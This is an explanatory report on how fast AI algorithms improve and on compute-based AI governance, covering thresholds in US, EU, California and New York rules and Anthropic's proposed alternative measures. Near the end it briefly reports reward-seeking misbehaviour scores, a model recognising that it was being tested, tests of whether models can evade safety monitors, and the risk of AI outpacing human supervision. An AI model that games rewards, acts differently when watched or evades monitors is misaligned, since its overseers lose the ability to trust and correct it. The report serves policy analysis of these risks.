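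Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a different kind of challenge in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed individual improvements from a small language model and found that these added up to less than a tenfold gain. They then trained the Transformer and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about eightfold in small runs to an estimated 77-fold at 2017 levels. Extending the curves to 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from adopting the Transformer and from learning to balance model size against training data.

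| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | Training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues on prices | Running open models, science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, by capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues on training | Selected improvements since the LSTM | 2.1× | Depends on the baseline |
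| Anson Ho at Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself | about 1.3× | under 10× in total |

The LSTM comparison resembles the extrapolation that Hernandez and Brown had proposed for finding how much their estimate missed by leaving out new capabilities. For language models, such an estimate appears to miss a great deal, since an eightfold advantage at small scale grows to a factor of hundreds at large scale. However, the researchers extended the curve to 2023 models that used about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM runs.

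If the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, then compute and algorithms can't be treated as independent trends and multiplied together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. Slower growth in compute would then slow measured algorithmic progress too. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

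Better data explains another part of the disagreement. Hernandez and Brown trained every image classifier on the same photographs, so their 44-fold saving excludes gains from better data. Studies that compare finished language models usually include those gains, because developers now filter their training text, pay experts to write more and generate some with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality has become cheaper.

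Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop from the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He roughly attributes a factor of eight to better data, six to cheaper hardware, five to learning methods and 2.5 to software optimisation. He stresses that he has never trained a language model and that other breakdowns would also fit. Ho agrees that data matters a lot but is not sure it explains everything, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very rapid gains.

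### Measuring capability directly

Direct measures cover all these sources of progress without separating them. Epoch AI now maintains Ho and colleagues' capability scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The two measures largely agree. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability scores to the logarithm of time horizons, it explained 85% of the variation in the latter.

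Direct measures are useful to a policymaker mainly because they can reveal a change that the inputs would miss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A direct measure shows such a change soon after it happens, but a forecast based on one can still be wrong when methods change. Extending the index's trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

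False alarms are common, however. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace within two or three months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where none had occurred. A single model's score can also be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend on the company's version of the index. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored within about a month's progress of the earlier trend, according to a company statement quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*.

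Capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale guarantees that one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature, so an apparent acceleration may partly reflect how the scale was built. Time horizons are measured in hours, but going from one hour to two may be a very different achievement from going from one week to two. Training compute has a proper unit, and a developer can calculate it before a model exists, whereas an index score requires a model to test.

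## How did the idea reach compute-based governance?

At the end of their 2018 OpenAI post on compute, Dario Amodei and Hernandez wrote that they could not tell from past growth how long the trend would last, but that a reasonable chance of rapid progress was reason enough to start work on safety and malicious use. They added that "foresight is essential to responsible policymaking". Governments have since taken up monitoring, public computing for researchers and legal limits based on training compute. Hernandez's work has a documented connection to some of these measures, while others only resemble his ideas, and sometimes other people had those ideas first.

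### Government monitoring

In June 2018, a month after the post appeared, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman cited the growth in training compute in testimony to two subcommittees of the US House science committee. This was the most direct way Hernandez's measurements reached lawmakers. Jack Clark, whom Hernandez credited with making the case for government measurement, had testified to a House oversight subcommittee that April, before OpenAI published the growth figure.

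Clark developed that case with Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argue that ordinary lawmaking is too slow for AI, so governments should build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials could then spot a harmful deployment or a strategically important new ability early. Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with pilot projects.

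Their proposal is broader than Hernandez's measurements, which tracked the inputs to research, because they also want governments to study systems already in use. A government with its own measurement staff would also depend less on figures chosen by the companies it monitors. The two lines of work were combined in 2022, when Clark and Hernandez both co-wrote the Anthropic paper on predictability and surprise, which called on governments to monitor the capabilities of deployed systems.

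### Public compute for academics

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers computing time, data and software, is the US programme closest to what the 2019 addendum and Hernandez recommended for academics. Its best-known origin is Stanford University's campaign for a "national research cloud". Congress passed a law at the start of 2021 ordering a task force to plan the resource, and in 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR closely resembles what OpenAI advised, but this does not show that the advice caused the programme.

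The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. This is progress, but on a much smaller scale than the task force had proposed.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe NAIRR and its British counterpart as explicit attempts to correct the imbalance between industry and everyone else. They add that professors who lack compute move to industry, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation of researchers, a consequence Hernandez did not stress. They also note that credits for commercial cloud services are quick to hand out and need no new institution, but can strengthen the few companies that dominate the market. Publicly owned machines avoid that problem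 but take longer to set up.

### Why govern compute?

Compute governance means that governments observe or steer AI development through the computing power it uses. Sastry and colleagues give its fullest defence. They observe that AI development depends on data, algorithms and compute, and that only compute is physical. A chip can do only one person's work at a time, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a published method at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot take it back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

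They argue that compute is detectable because large training runs need conspicuous buildings. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a facility can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut off a user. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but they cannot measure a research team's talent this way. The concentrated supply chain helps with all three, since a single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

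Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that each of these properties has limits. A satellite image may reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing, so governments would need reports from the owners, which raises privacy concerns. Companies could also spread training across many sites. And counting chips differs from counting the operations used to train a model. Hernandez worked on counting operations, and researchers had not fully standardised the method in 2024.

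They consider policies ranging from using public compute figures to estimate what a developer can build, which is close to what Hernandez had in mind, to an international chip registry and hardware that enforces limits on training. They disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and revisiting any controls regularly.

The paper's connection to Hernandez is easy to document. Girish Sastry, its first author, also worked on the 2019 addendum. The paper cites Amodei and Hernandez on the role of graphics chips in the rise of modern AI, and Hernandez and Brown on algorithmic efficiency. A report on AI trends from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also credits Hernandez among the researchers it builds on. But both draw on his work only for evidence. Sastry and colleagues use Epoch AI's six-month doubling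 time for the growth rate instead of OpenAI's 3.4 months. Their case for control depends on the physical properties of chips, which Hernandez had not studied.

### The legal thresholds

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because they can take effect before there is a model to test. The main ones are:

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the federal government of training; share results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
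| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, Commission enforcement a year later |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
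| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules forbids a large training run or requires a licence for one. The 2023 order mainly gave the government information it had previously received only when companies announced their models. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the order's general threshold, so the threshold was meant for future systems. The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

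Unlike the American thresholds, Europe's lower one of 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which its developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of over $100 million. Later amendments replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more models each year.

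Congress may still replace the state rules. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### What happens to a fixed line as methods improve

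Hernandez's efficiency research creates an obvious problem for every number in the table. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, then a capability that once required a regulated training run will eventually need only an unregulated one. How soon depends on the rate of improvement, and the estimates differ widely:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for a 10²⁶ capability two years later | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ |
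|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold (near the 2024 study of language models) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

The threefold rate is a reasonable middle case. At that rate, a model trained with just over the American threshold of compute in January 2025 could be matched in January 2027 by one barely over the European threshold. Even at Hernandez's slowest rate, which comes from a period and a type of model that may not represent today's, an equivalent model would fall below 10²⁶ almost immediately. The calculation assumes that efficiency gains apply equally at every scale. The research on the Transformer and the LSTM gives some reason to doubt this.

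In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why this need not make a threshold useless. Better methods and cheaper chips let more people reach a given capability (the access effect), but they also let the biggest spenders go further than before (the performance effect). Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year while hardware becomes twice as efficient every two years. After two years, a model that cost $100 million costs about $5.6 million, an 18-fold reduction, and a company that spends $100 million again gets 18 times as much effective compute.

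So the right threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to learn about new capabilities before they spread can monitor the developers that spend the most on training, and a fixed threshold may work for years if their training runs keep growing. A government worried about one particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, would have to lower the threshold every year until it covered small companies and university laboratories. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that this cannot go on indefinitely, and they want governments to use the time between an ability's first appearance and its spread to prepare defences.

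Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, is more critical of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that the existing thresholds are likely to fail. Better data, further training and extra computation while answering can all improve a model without a matching increase in the compute counted for its original training. She also thinks policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do. Hernandez's own work on unpredictable capabilities supports this point.

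Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest role for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), as a first filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look and spares most developers any paperwork. They argue that tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions it needs. Sastry and colleagues similarly call training compute a high-level proxy and expect better measures of capability to allow better-targeted rules.

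This reply answers much of Hooker's criticism, because a filter that catches some harmless models does little damage if the next step takes little effort. It is a weaker answer on dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines, so the defence depends on revising the threshold. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. To use these powers well, officials need a current estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but Hernandez and Brown's public record has been abandoned and no longer supplies one.

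### Frontier models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, which made the problem concrete. Anthropic had already said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

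Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the figure the same day. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) all use a great deal of it.

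Kaplan's explanation is hard to reconcile with the study of "secret sauce", which attributed progress at the frontier mainly to compute. He has access to private figures that outside researchers lack, but Anthropic also has a policy position to defend, because it has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. The operation counts are strong evidence that 10²⁶ is a poor marker of capability, but weaker evidence for how much progress came from algorithms. Outsiders cannot work that out without compute figures for individual models.

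The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a discussion started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, SB 53 would cover the company as a frontier developer but would require it to publish reports only on new models above that threshold. A model near the threshold could fall on either side depending on how compute is counted. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's figure does, while the EU's act also mentions the generation of synthetic data. backslashN was more worried about international agreements, many of which rely on inspectors finding large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the agreements' designers assumed, a secret project is easier to hide.

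The simplest response is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, so the law may eventually need a threshold based on capability. Constantin (2026) reported that the company wanted the law to go beyond disclosure and let governments stop the release of risky models.

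David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but thought a 10²⁵ compute threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that more companies will cross any fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper. But the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt a start-up until it became a large business.

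### What Anthropic would measure instead

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly responds to a different proposal. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is a model's average error at predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. A laboratory would not pass each limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve.

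But loss misses whatever a model gains afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also objected, according to 凤凰网, that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. He added that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less: misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to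 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add several measures, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*: a capability score taken after all training has finished, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure concerns the possibility that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first set of public figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

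All of these are harder to verify than a count of operations. An outsider can estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran, but only someone inside the company can test an unreleased model. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories with access similar to employees'. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this.
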